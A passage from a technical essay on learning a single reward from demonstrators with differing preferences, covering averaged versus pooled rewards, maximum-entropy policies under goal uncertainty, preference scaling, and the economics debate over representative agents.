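The averaged weights (2, 2) get both of these comparisons right, but they don't make a planner toss the coin. When m is 0.4, always taking F scores just as well as tossing a coin, so a greedy planner may well always take F, and type 2 would then get nothing. The learner has to add the coin toss deliberately, or alternate between the roads if the same people travel every day.

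An averaged reward also needn't lead to a compromise. With 70% type 1 drivers, the averaged weights are (2.8, 1.2) and the best road is F even when m is 0.6. F maximises the average, at 2.8, but gives type 2 nothing, while M would give everyone 2.4. A designer who cares about the worst-off passenger should choose M, but no weighted average of the two rewards accounts for that concern. F is a reasonable choice for a single passenger of unknown type, who has a 70% chance of being type 1, but if both groups use the same car every day, type 2 loses every time.

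### When the learner can try again

A compromise is useless if only the right answer counts. Suppose a passenger rejects every road except their favourite, and the car can keep trying. M then never succeeds, and neither does always offering the likeliest road if that road isn't the favourite.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, work out the best policy for such a problem. The learner has a belief pᵢ that the hidden goal is i, and on each try it aims for goal i with probability qᵢ, which stays the same from one try to the next. If the goal is i, the expected number of tries is 1/qᵢ. Averaged over the learner's belief, it is

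Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

We minimise this using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that the q's sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each qᵢ to zero gives pᵢ/qᵢ² = λ, so qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. With beliefs of 80% and 20%, the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the best policy tries the more likely goal 67% of the time.

| Policy with beliefs of 80% and 20% | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Always try the likelier goal | infinite |
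| Try each half the time | 2 |
| Try each in proportion to belief (80/20) | 2 |
| Try each in proportion to the square root of belief (67/33) | 1.8 |
| Try the likelier goal first, then the other | 1.2 |

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also produces the square-root policy if the reward for each goal is ½ log pᵢ, because the exponential of that reward is √pᵢ. If a fitted reward equals log pᵢ, as it does when pooled shares serve as beliefs, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 gives the same policy. By contrast, the advice for removing demonstrators' mistakes is to lower the temperature.

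The last row of the table doesn't come from the paper, and it limits what the theorem supports. A learner that remembers its failures should try the goals in order of likelihood, without randomness. Eysenbach and Levine motivate the problem with a physician who prescribes one drug after another until the patient recovers, but a physician remembers which drugs failed. The square-root rule fits a learner that can't remember which tries failed, such as a robot that restarts from the same state after each failure.

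A second theorem in Eysenbach and Levine's paper gives a reason to randomise on a single try. It shows that a policy's expected reward plus its entropy equals its lowest expected reward over a set of alternative rewards. Each alternative adds −log q(a) to the original reward of action a, for some probability distribution q over actions. If F and S both have a reward of −0.02, this set contains both types' true rewards, which are 4 and 0 in one order or the other. Maximum-entropy training then produces a fair coin flip between F and S, and the theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least about 0.67 whichever type is in the car. The coin flip's expected reward is actually 2 for either type, so the guarantee is weak.

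### Whose preferences count for more

Every average of rewards depends on the scale of each person's weights. Suppose half the drivers have weights (4, 0), as before, and the other half have (0, 12). The speed weight minus the safety weight is +4 for the first half and −12 for the second, so averaging the weights gives −4, a strong preference for S. The pooled fit to choices between F and S gives about −0.04, almost indifference.

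The pooled fit is close to a head count, because making a strong preference stronger barely changes the recorded shares. It switches to favouring F if type 1 drivers make up 51% of the population, whereas the averaged weights favour F only when type 1's share exceeds 75%.

Neither answer is neutral. The head count ignores how much each person cares. The averaged weights are an unreliable measure of it, because maximum-entropy IRL infers the size of a driver's weights from how rarely the driver makes mistakes. Someone who cares no more than others but chooses more carefully would get larger weights and so more influence. A reward difference of 4 between the roads means taking the worse one once in 56 trips, and a difference of 12 means once in about 163,000. Nobody records that many trips per driver, so a fitted difference of 12 mostly reflects the learner's penalty on large weights.

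Scaling every weight vector to length 1, as the heart-transplant method does, removes this advantage but creates another. Suppose type 1 has a weight of 4 on speed and −10 on collisions, while type 2 has a weight of 4 on safety and −50 on collisions. After scaling, type 1's weight on speed is 0.37 and type 2's weight on safety is 0.08. Type 2 loses most of its influence over the choice of road because it cares more about collisions, even if the roads don't differ in collisions.

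Recorded choices show how each person ranks the options and how consistently, but not how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Someone has to decide how to weigh them, and it's better to write that decision down than to let the weighting follow from the fitting procedure.

Even when rewards are on an agreed scale, their average may not belong to the same family of functions. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) show that, for options that a group shares, an average of people's utility functions stays in the same family only if the utilities are separable in the parameter that distinguishes the people. Linear rewards over fixed features meet this condition, since averaging them only averages the weights.

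A single compromise reward doesn't work when people differ in patience. If one person discounts each step by 0.5 and another by 0.9, their average puts a weight of 0.70 on the next step and 0.53 on the one after. The weight is multiplied by 0.70 at the first step and 0.76 at the second, and the multiplier approaches 0.9 at later steps. A single discount factor would multiply the weight by the same amount at every step, so a standard planner can't represent the compromise, even though it can easily represent each person.

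### The representative agent in economics

Economists have argued for decades about a method similar to the pooled fit. Many models of a whole economy replace its consumers with a representative agent, one imaginary person whose choices match the consumers' combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, concludes that economists should abandon the representative agent.

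One of Kirman's objections is another form of the changed-menu problem. A representative who matched the population before a policy change may respond to the change differently from the population. He cites a model of the stock market in which new borrowing rules affect only some traders. The representative built from the old market then predicts wrongly, and economists would need a different one for the new market. He also points out that a failed test of such a model is hard to interpret. It may mean that the theory of behaviour is wrong, or only that the population doesn't behave like one person.

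Another objection is that the representative can prefer situation A to situation B although every consumer prefers B, even if it predicts total demand perfectly before and after the change. Economists infer the representative's preferences from total purchases, but each person's welfare depends on their own share of those purchases, which the totals don't reveal. Kirman credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison, who constructed it in 1984 with just two consumers.

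Even in a very simple setting, a pooled reward can rank one option above another that every type prefers. The pooled weights (−4.6, −4.6) rank the slow, dangerous road above the middle road with m = 0.6, although the middle road is worth 2.4 to both types and the slow, dangerous road is worth 0 to both. An average of the types' own weights can't make this mistake, because if every type prefers B to A, then wᵢ·(φ_B − φ_A) is positive for every i, and so is any average of these values with positive shares. This holds however the learner scales each type's weights, so the choice of scale matters only where the types disagree. This is a strong reason to build a compromise from separately fitted rewards when the data allow it.

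In economics, the size of such mistakes depends on the case. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, says it would go too far to banish representative consumers. In his 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income is enough to bring the representative into agreement with the real consumers. He also constructs a much worse case, in which a price doubles and all the real consumers need 56% more income than the representative does to compensate. But that example requires a good that people buy more of as its price rises, which is rare. He shows that large errors can't occur if the representative spends the same share of income on each good at every income level, as in most macroeconomic models. In a 2006 version of the paper, Jerison again argues that the errors are probably small in most macroeconomic applications.

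The representative consumer's preferences also deserve some authority when a planner always distributes income to maximize some measure of social welfare, because total demand then matches that of a single consumer with the planner's preferences. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that the converse doesn't hold, so finding that one consumer fits total demand is no evidence that anybody has distributed income well.

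These reassurances apply only to representatives that predict total demand correctly at every price and income. Jerison notes that the errors could only grow if the representative's demand differed from the population's. A reward fitted to pooled demonstrations often doesn't meet this condition, because it can match every recorded share on one menu and be far off on another.
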